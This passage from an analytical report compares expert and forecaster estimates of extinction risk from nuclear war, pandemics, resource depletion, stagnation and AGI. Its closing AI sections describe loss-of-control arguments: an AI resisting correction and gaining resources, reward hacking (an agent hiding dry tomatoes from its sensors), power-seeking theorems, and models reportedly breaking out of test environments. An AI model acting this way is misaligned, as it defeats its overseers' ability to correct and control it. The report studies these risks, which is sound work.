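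Replacing these steps still doesn't bring the estimated extinction risk close to Ord's figure. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. Using 1 in 10,000 for the third step, and leaving out the averaging, gives about 1 in 180,000 per century.

The physical case against extinction is fairly strong. In the famine model, a war between the United States and Russia leaves about 1,080 kilocalories of food per person a day, even if everyone shares equally, wastes nothing and eats the crops now fed to animals. A body at rest burns about 1,140, so equal sharing would eventually kill everyone. But the world would not share equally, and losses would differ greatly from place to place. In the same scenario, Australia's main crops and sea fish yield 24% more food than normal in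 the second year.

Permanent collapse, which Ord counts and Grilo does not, is the more plausible way to reach a figure like Ord's. Grilo thinks a nuclear war is very unlikely to cause a worldwide collapse, and cites an estimate that the largest possible first strike, by Russia, could destroy an area equal to about 3.4% of the world's urban land. But a small share of the land can hold a large share of the refineries, ports and transformers that everyone else depends on.

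The tournament's forecasters were closer to Ord than to Grilo. Superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, which the tournament counted as extinction. Nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%. The ratios of these medians suggest that superforecasters expected roughly 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts roughly 1 in 15.

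Those ratios look high given the forecasters' own reasoning. Several teams thought some people would survive almost any war, on Pacific islands or in the highlands of New Guinea, and one noted that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. The way the tournament asked its questions may have inflated the numbers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested them.

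Even some people who work on reducing existential risk treat nuclear war mainly as a threat of mass death. One commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* put the chance of nuclear war directly causing extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%, and judged nuclear projects mostly by the casualties they could prevent. The commenter saw more danger in an all-out war that combined nuclear and biological weapons.

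### Engineered pandemics

Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war. One reason for ranking them so high is that pathogens multiply, so a single release can spread wherever people travel, whereas a nuclear arsenal holds a fixed number of warheads. Dangerous pathogens are also becoming cheaper and easier to make, while building a nuclear arsenal takes the resources of a state. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a near-apocalyptic ideology that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon.

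Deliberate design could also make a pandemic more likely to cause extinction. Among natural epidemics, the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, and diseases brought by Europeans killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. But to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached, and nothing in nature selects for that combination. A designer could aim for it, for example by giving a lethal agent a long incubation period so that it infected most of humanity before anyone fell ill. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that predators might be unable to keep them in check.

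The tournament's superforecasters gave estimates that fit this reasoning, which Hadshar lists alongside Ord's. They thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 1% against 0.8%. But they thought an engineered pathogen more likely to cause extinction, at 0.01% against 0.0018%.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would start such a pandemic. A contagious weapon is hard to aim and may kill the attacker's own people, so most governments and terrorists have better options. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a virus both very deadly and very contagious. People can also defend themselves. For example, island states that closed their borders early in the Covid-19 pandemic tended to lose fewer people. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, call the chance of extinction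 from a bioweapon alone extremely low, though they do not rule it out.

Other estimates agree with Ord's that pathogens are a greater risk than nuclear war. They include an informal 2008 survey of researchers by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and a 2015 review by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Bridget Williams, lead author of the 2024 nuclear survey, collected the biological figures alongside the tournament's.

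| Source | What it estimates | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 2.05% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2115 | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament, experts in each field | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 1.01% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.012% |

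Only the superforecasters rate nuclear war as a greater risk than pathogens, and they put the risk from pathogens far lower than Ord does. The experts' figure for pathogens rests on very few people, since fourteen biological-risk experts answered the first survey and only seven answered the last. The organisers had also recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. Williams writes that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below nuclear war, but this seems to conflict with the experts' medians of 1.01% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. The forecasters never debated the risk from pathogens, because the organisers feared that discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

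The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so it does not show which group to trust. Accuracy over three years also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The biological forecasts will face an earlier test in 2030. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then.

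Premise 1 depends on the combined size of these risks. Nuclear war and pathogens together come to about 3.4% over a century on Ord's figures, 1.6% by 2100 on the experts' and 0.09% on the superforecasters'. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a twenty-year wait for AGI would carry a risk of about 0.7%, 0.4% or 0.02%. The superforecasters put all non-human causes at only 0.0043% by 2100, so on all these estimates most of the background risk comes from people. But even Ord's total averages only about a sixth of the 0.2% a year in this report's earlier invented example, where building AGI beat never building it over 200 years.

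### A war that humanity survives

Nuclear war could affect humanity's prospects much more by changing how people build AGI than by killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Careful AGI development depends on that ability, because governments and companies have to share warnings, check each other's claims and trust that rivals won't use a pause to get ahead. Countries that had just fought a nuclear war would find this much harder. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that a nuclear war's most important effect on the very long-term future might be its influence on whether liberal democracies or dictatorships develop AGI.

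In the earlier example, twenty years of safety work lowered the risk from AGI from 20% to 10%. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening during those years and would undo the whole reduction. The expected risk from AGI would then be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20%, or 10.5%. The extra half percentage point is about four times the nuclear experts' estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes extinction by 2050, and fifty times the superforecasters'.

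A war could also delay AGI by decades if it destroyed chip factories and data centres, and the survivors might use that time to prepare for it. But they would be rebuilding with fewer resources and more enemies, and might care more about the advantage AGI gave them than about its safety.

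## Resource depletion and technological stagnation

A nuclear war could leave its survivors short of fuel, metals and fertiliser within weeks. Ordinary depletion would bring the same shortages over decades, usually with some warning, because materials get more expensive as they get harder to extract. Higher prices encourage people to use less, recycle, look for new deposits or switch to something else. It is hard to see how depletion alone could kill everyone, since subsistence farmers use little oil or copper. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think resource depletion, pollution and soil erosion could make civilisation considerably less resilient, but they find a direct link to extinction implausible.

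The oil shocks of the 1970s show how strongly people respond to prices. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), crude oil cost ten times as much in 1980 as at the start of the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year after the first shock. After the second shock, in 1979, consumption fell and took ten years to recover. At the pace before 1973, the world would have reached its 2025 level of oil consumption by the mid-1980s. An embargo and a revolution caused these shocks, but buyers would also respond to high prices caused by depletion.

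Prices are a much weaker warning of scarcity when nobody owns the resource. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer pays for the pump and the power, but not for the water that the neighbours will lack in twenty years. Fish stocks and the climate have the same problem.

### Why dividing reserves by use misleads

Reserves are the part of a known deposit that companies could extract profitably today. Resources also include deposits that nobody can mine profitably yet and deposits that geologists only expect to find. Dividing reserves by a year's production gives the reserves-to-production ratio, which Energy Institute (2024) defines as the time the reserves would last if production continued at the same rate.

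The table gives this ratio for fossil fuels, phosphate rock and copper, which the United States added to its list of critical minerals in 2025. The oil and gas reserves are 2020 figures from the European Nuclear Society's *Energy reserves*. The phosphate figures come from *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026), and the copper figures come from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026).

| Resource | Reserves | Yearly use | Reserves ÷ use | Substitutes |
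|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,074 billion tonnes | about 9 billion tonnes | about 120 years | Solar, wind, nuclear, gas |
| Oil | 245 billion tonnes | just under 5 billion tonnes | about 50 years | Electric vehicles, biofuels |
| Natural gas | 199 trillion cubic metres | about 4.2 trillion cubic metres | about 47 years | Heat pumps, other power sources |
| Phosphate rock | 73 billion tonnes | 250 million tonnes | 292 years | None in farming |
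| Copper | 980 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 43 years | Aluminium, optical fibre, plastics |

Dividing copper reserves by annual production, which gives a date around 2068, does not show when copper will run out. In 1970, reserves were about 280 million tonnes and mines produced about 6 million tonnes a year, so the same calculation would have had copper running out around 2017. Miners have produced about 712 million tonnes since then, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as in 1970. USGS (2026), the US government's geological survey, compares reserves to a working inventory. Proving that a deposit is profitable takes expensive drilling, and a company with forty years of ore has little reason to pay for more. Flanagan puts identified copper resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered ones at about 3.5 billion, which together would last over 200 years at the present rate of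 mining.

The ratio can also overstate how long reserves will last, because it assumes that production never grows. Jasinski's figures imply that fertiliser makers' use of phosphate will rise by about 1.9% a year until 2029. If phosphate mining kept growing at that rate, the reserves would last about 100 years instead of 292.

Jasinski sees no imminent shortage of phosphate, although phosphorus at first looks like the most worrying of the three cases because crops cannot grow without it. Jasinski puts phosphate resources at over 300 billion tonnes, and farming doesn't destroy phosphorus as an engine destroys oil, so people can recover some of it from manure and sewage. The more immediate danger is political, since Morocco has about two-thirds of the reserves. A war or an export ban there could cause a shortage long before phosphate rock ran out.

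Fossil fuels will probably do intolerable damage to the climate before they run out. Burning the world's coal reserves alone would release roughly 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as all energy use releases in 60 years at today's rate. Demand may also fall before supply does. In *IEA*, an article on the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook, Evans and Nam (2025) report that under governments' stated policies, coal was at or near its peak, oil would peak around 2030 and gas would peak by 2035. Fossil fuels still supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, but renewables grew by more than any other source.

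### The Limits to Growth

The best-known argument that depletion could bring down civilisation is *The Limits to Growth*, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an association concerned with long-term global problems. The group built a computer model, World3, that links population, industrial capital, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources, and used it to produce twelve scenarios running to 2100.

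In World3, population and industry grow faster as they get larger, because more people have more children and more factories produce the means to build more factories. Both use up a fixed stock of resources. As the stock shrinks, extraction takes more of industry's capital, which leaves less for new investment. Industrial output falls, so farms get fewer machines and less fertiliser, food runs short and the death rate rises.

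This happens in the "business as usual" scenario. Doubling the initial stock of resources does not prevent the collapse, because growth continues for longer and pollution ruins harvests and health instead. In another scenario, unprecedented technical progress reduces the collapse to a moderate decline, but the technology becomes so expensive that farming, health and education suffer. People avoid a steep decline only in a "stabilised world", where they stop pursuing industrial growth and spend more on health, education and pollution control. As the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) explains, people survive even in the scenarios that end in collapse, but they are much worse off than earlier generations.

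Graham Turner compared these scenarios with real data in 2008 and 2012 and found that business as usual fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that the scenarios with double the resources and with rapid technical progress fitted best, while the stabilised world fitted worst. Only one of the two best fits ends in collapse, but they differ little until after 2020, so data up to 2019 could not show which one the world was following.

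In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit fifty years of data as closely as possible. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with business as usual. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

There are several reasons not to rely on this result. The new version predicts that non-renewable resources run out, but its fit for those resources is worse than under business as usual. Nobody knows how large the real stock is, so the team used changes in fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in. The best-fitting parameters include a labour-force participation rate of 102%, which would mean that more people work than are of working age. Every source of energy the Energy Institute tracks grew in 2025, a year after the predicted collapse could have begun. Nebel and colleagues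 warn against relying on the timing.

They did get overshoot and collapse in every variation they tried. But all the variations share the model's structure, in which growth depends on a stock that only shrinks and the relations between the parts never change. The test therefore can't show whether the real economy has the same structure.

### The economists' reply and a bet

Many economists objected to that structure from the beginning. World3 leaves out much of the effect of prices, which encourage people to find more of a scarce material or use something else. Copper wires used to carry most telephone calls, but optical fibre, which is made of glass, now carries many of them. In the economists' view, people need the service a material provides, and there is usually more than one way to provide it.

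In 1980, the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass famines, to a bet on resource scarcity. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them any increase in the total price after inflation by 1990, and they would pay him any decrease. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

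Simon was right that population growth need not make metals scarcer, but he was also lucky. Prices were high in 1980, a severe recession followed, and the cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900. Ten years is also too short to test for depletion.

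The bet also did not test the danger of pollution, which causes the collapse in the scenario with double the resources. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon another bet, on fifteen trends including temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, saying that human welfare mattered rather than the state of the environment.

### Running short of ideas and people

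Substitution works only while people keep inventing substitutes, so the risk of technological stagnation is a better argument for AGI than resource depletion itself. If invention slows, humanity could be left with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and polluting industries, but without the technology to make them safe.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels for lack of a good alternative. A stall today could leave humanity at a similarly dangerous level of technology.

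*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the main evidence that invention is getting harder. They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort just as often to keep growth constant.

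*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models a shrinking population. A long-run average of 1.5 children per woman would shrink the population by about 1% a year. In the simplest case, each researcher stays equally productive and living standards initially grow by 2% a year. Growth then slows in proportion to the population. Added up over all future years, it comes to 2% ÷ 1%, or 2, which multiplies living standards by e², about 7.4. Living standards then level off while the population dwindles towards zero.

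If ideas also get harder to find, the ceiling on living standards is much lower. In Jones's model, living standards eventually level off at (1 + βg/n)^(1/β) times their starting level, where g is the initial growth rate, n is the rate at which the population shrinks, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the US economy. With g at 2% and n at 1%, the multiple is 7^(1/3), or about 1.9, so living standards never double.

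AGI could make research less dependent on birth rates, because people can copy a program much faster than they can raise and train a scientist. However, some steps in this argument for building AGI are weaker than others.

Bloom and colleagues' evidence is strong for the industries they studied, but it does not show that progress is about to stop. They measure percentage growth, which gets harder to maintain if each invention adds a fixed amount. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Output statistics also miss some results of research, such as safer cars and cleaner air.

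The shortage of people is some way off. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. About one person in a thousand is now a full-time researcher. Even if the population stayed constant, the number of researchers could double every 13 years for about 86 years before one person in ten was doing research. The added researchers might be less able on average, but billions of people never get the education that would show whether they could do research. AI that falls well short of AGI could also do some of the work.

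Jones's ceiling would also arrive gradually. In the example with β at 3, growth is still about 0.36% a year after fifty years of shrinking population. Fertility might recover, because groups that have many children make up a growing share of each generation. But the slow pace could encourage people to ignore the problem, and Jones finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become trapped in permanent decline.

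Whether stagnation leads to catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. If the risk from nuclear war and pathogens stayed at Toby Ord's estimate of about 3.4% a century, humanity would have a 71% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 3% chance of lasting 10,000. At the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.12% a century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 89%. MacAskill himself notes that stagnation ends as soon as one society starts innovating again, so it would last a very long time only if every culture on Earth stayed stagnant.

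Risk might not stay constant, either. Much of the concern about engineered pandemics involves techniques biologists have not yet invented. If research stalled, people would face fewer new weapons and have longer to build defences against the old ones, though in some growth models richer societies spend more on safety. A stall today would also be less dangerous than one in the 1920s, because people already know how to make solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors, and the main obstacles to building enough of them are money and politics.

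The risk of stagnation is a reason to build AGI eventually rather than never, especially over thousands of years. It is a much weaker reason to hurry, because nothing in Bloom's or Jones's work suggests that research would stop if we waited twenty years.

### Rebuilding without easy coal and oil

Depletion could also make it harder to recover from some other disaster. The Industrial Revolution started with coal that miners could reach with picks, and the first commercial oil well in Pennsylvania struck oil at only 21 metres. Much of today's oil comes from under the sea or from rock that drillers have to fracture. Survivors of a collapse might be unable to reach it and could remain permanently at a pre-industrial level, which would count as an existential catastrophe even though people survived.

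Coal is the easier case. Britain mined roughly 1.5 billion tonnes between 1800 and 1850, about a 700th of today's world reserves. *Energy Study 2014*, from Germany's geological survey (BGR), reports large coal deposits on every continent. Some thick seams, such as those in Wyoming, are shallow enough for open-pit mining, but clearing the tens of metres of rock above them would be slow without diesel machines.

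Survivors would also have things that eighteenth-century Britain did not. The ruins of cities would contain hundreds of millions of tonnes of refined copper and far more steel, so people could melt down scrap instead of mining ore. They could generate electricity with existing dams or build small ones. Brazilian firms still make iron with charcoal instead of coal, and hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas from burning wood during the Second World War. Above all, survivors would know what is possible, and some books and machines would remain.

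None of this proves that they would succeed. Making charcoal takes a lot of forest, which would compete with farmland, and industrialisation from scratch has happened only once, with plenty of cheap coal. A second collapse would be harder to recover from than the first if people had used up the remaining shallow coal in between. MacAskill therefore counts preserving easily accessible coal as another reason to stop burning it, which governments can act on without AGI.

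### What AI itself uses

AI also adds to the demand for energy and materials. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

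Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and that the agency expects it to use 33,600 in 2030. Data centres would therefore grow from about 1.7% to 3% of world electricity use, and account for roughly a tenth of the increase. The data centre figures include email, video and banking as well as AI.

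Even data centres' current electricity use is uncertain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, while the Energy Institute publishes an S&P Global count of 788. Efficiency may not hold the total down. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power needed for each AI task is falling very fast, yet data centres' consumption rose by 17% that year because people used AI more and for more demanding work.

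Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can still strain local grids. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the agency does not expect developers to build them all. By 2030, it expects coal to supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China, and gas to supply about 60% for data centres in the United States. According to TRT Haber's *Veri merkezleri 2030'a kadar yüzde 70 daha fazla karbon emisyonu yaratacak*, a Turkish report on the same outlook, the sector's emissions are on course to rise by 70% by 2030. These emissions will come before any contribution AGI might make to clean energy.

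Metals and water are smaller constraints worldwide. An analyst quoted in PHCPPros' *US advances wide range of mining projects this year* says a one-gigawatt AI data centre can need up to 50,000 tons of copper. The agency's main scenario adds about 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. At the analyst's upper figure, that would take 6 million tons, or about 6% of four years of mined copper at the 2025 rate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than 0.02% of the country's total withdrawals. Generating their electricity consumed over ten times as much. Even modest demand can strain supplies in a dry county.

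The agency expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction for several years. These shortages come from a lack of factories rather than ore, and suppliers can relieve them by building more factories. Meanwhile, data centres compete for transformers with the wind and solar farms meant to replace fossil fuels.

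## The risk from AGI itself, compared with the others

By the estimates above, nuclear war and pathogens together have a 0.09% to 3.4% chance of ending humanity or ruining its future this century. Building AGI to protect against them makes sense only if it adds less risk than it removes.

### How AGI could cause a catastrophe

Loss of control is the danger that researchers discuss most. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so they may give an AI a goal that doesn't match. Whatever the goal, the AI is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps the goal unchanged, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own design, it may become so capable that its overseers can't stop it.

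Misuse doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead, some possibly deadlier than any known. A more capable system might help a small group design deadly pathogens.

A few people might also use AGI to seize power and keep it. Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AGI could replace them. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of a milder outcome, in which two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly.

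### What people estimate

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that this is most of the 1 in 6 risk he estimated from all causes combined. His AI estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and it doesn't cover the risk from people misusing an AI that obeys them.

AI Impacts has instead polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in 2022 the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. The first question includes loss of control, so if the answers were consistent, its figure would be at least as high as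 the second. The wording alone evidently changes the result by a factor of two or more.

Of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, 1,321 estimated the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. That question had no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years.

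The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI: 3% among 32 AI experts, 2% among 48 experts on other risks and 0.38% among 89 superforecasters. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 2%. The tournament's organisers later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates cover a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction.

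In its 2026 survey, the institute asked experts about a less extreme outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The chance of extinction must be lower, since most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors.

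Some people who build these systems are more worried. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models low, as MyJoyOnline reports. He gave no calculation for the 10% figure, which is a personal estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

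Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Averages therefore depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk answered a question similar to the one in the 2023 survey, their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the survey. People who attend such events are more likely to be worried already.

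### The risks side by side

The table uses the three sets of estimates that cover several dangers at once. The non-AI figures come from the preceding sections.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.01%, without pandemics | No figure here | 0.0043% | Survival record, geology, astronomy |
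| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | Near misses, climate models, judgement |
| Pathogens | 3.3%, engineered only | 1.01% | 0.012% | Past epidemics, judgement |
| Resource depletion | No figure here | No figure here | No figure here | A direct route to extinction looks implausible |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | Judgement |
| AI compared with the other figures combined | 2.9 times | 1.9 times | 4.2 times | |

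All three put AI above the other listed dangers combined. The gap is smaller for global catastrophes short of extinction. In July 2023, Metaculus users estimated that if a global catastrophe happened, there was a 41% chance AI would be the cause, compared with 33% for nuclear war and 27% for biotechnology.

Whether AGI removes more risk than it brings depends on how far ahead one looks. A generous assumption is that an AGI that turned out well would immediately end all the other listed risks, which would otherwise continue at the same rate forever. On that assumption, the other risks would take about 300 years to add up to the risk from AI on Ord's figures, about 150 years on the experts' and about 330 on the superforecasters'. Over this century alone, AGI would bring more risk than it removes on all three sets of figures.

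The list leaves out some dangers, including technologies nobody has invented yet. Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 leaves about 7% for everything except AI, which shortens his 300 years to about 140. The tournament's totals for extinction were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Subtracting AI's share gives about 75 years for the experts and 50 for the superforecasters. This subtraction is rough because the median total need not equal the sum of the medians for each risk. The calculation also counts dangers nobody can name among those AGI would end, although AGI might help people invent some of them.

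### Why the rows are hard to compare

The estimate of one super-eruption about every 17,000 years comes from counting known deposits, and a newly discovered one would change it only a little. The risk from AGI can't be estimated this way because nobody has ever built an AGI. Mandel calls this an extreme case of the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which past events resemble the one in question. Someone might compare AGI with earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been bad for other species.

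A 10% estimate for AGI is therefore a degree of belief, and a single discovery about alignment might reasonably move it to 1% or 50%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It can still be used in an expected-value calculation, but the result will be no more reliable than the estimate. There is also little evidence on who judges such risks well. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. The other rows also involve plenty of judgement. For example, the rate of super-eruptions is a frequency, but the chance that one would end humanity is a matter of judgement.

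Estimates also differ on whether they assume that AGI gets built. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century, and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, will report a 10% risk. For a decision about whether to build it, the relevant number is 20%. Ord's figure and the tournament's don't assume that AGI arrives, so they may understate the risk of building it. If that risk were twice as high, the periods above would roughly double. One question in the 2023 survey did assume AI that can outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of those who answered it gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

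The categories overlap as well. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the deaths could be counted in either the pathogen row or the AI row. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if it advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

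The estimators' temperament and how they were recruited probably affect the figures in every row. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is a reason to trust the ratio of AI risk to the other listed dangers more than the percentages themselves. Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but the ratio varies only from about 2 to 4.

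### The case that the estimates are too high

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for worrying about loss of control depends on a claim nobody has established, that AIs will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. This is much harder to show than that AIs will seek some power, which is itself harder to show than that power would help them achieve many different goals. The two weaker claims don't imply an existential catastrophe. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

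Misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but harmless. Training has produced stranger results, as in one experiment where researchers rewarded an agent when few tomatoes looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

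He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) about AIs that keep their options open. In a simplified version, an AI can switch itself off, or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If the ten outcomes are given different values at random, being off will be the best outcome in only one case in ten, so most of these possible AIs would prefer to stay on. The proof is sound, but training doesn't set values at random. A decent person who meets an old woman at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her instead of helping, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

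Thorstad adds that designers could replace the off state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep forever. By the same counting argument, most AIs would then enter those states. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as evidence about real systems. GPT-4o's refusal is weaker evidence, since a system can describe the right behaviour and then do something else. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Nolan quotes, pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Those incidents show AIs breaking out of their limits, but not trying to disempower humanity, so they don't establish the claim that Thorstad disputes. Even so, a gap in the argument for high risk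 doesn't show that the risk is low.

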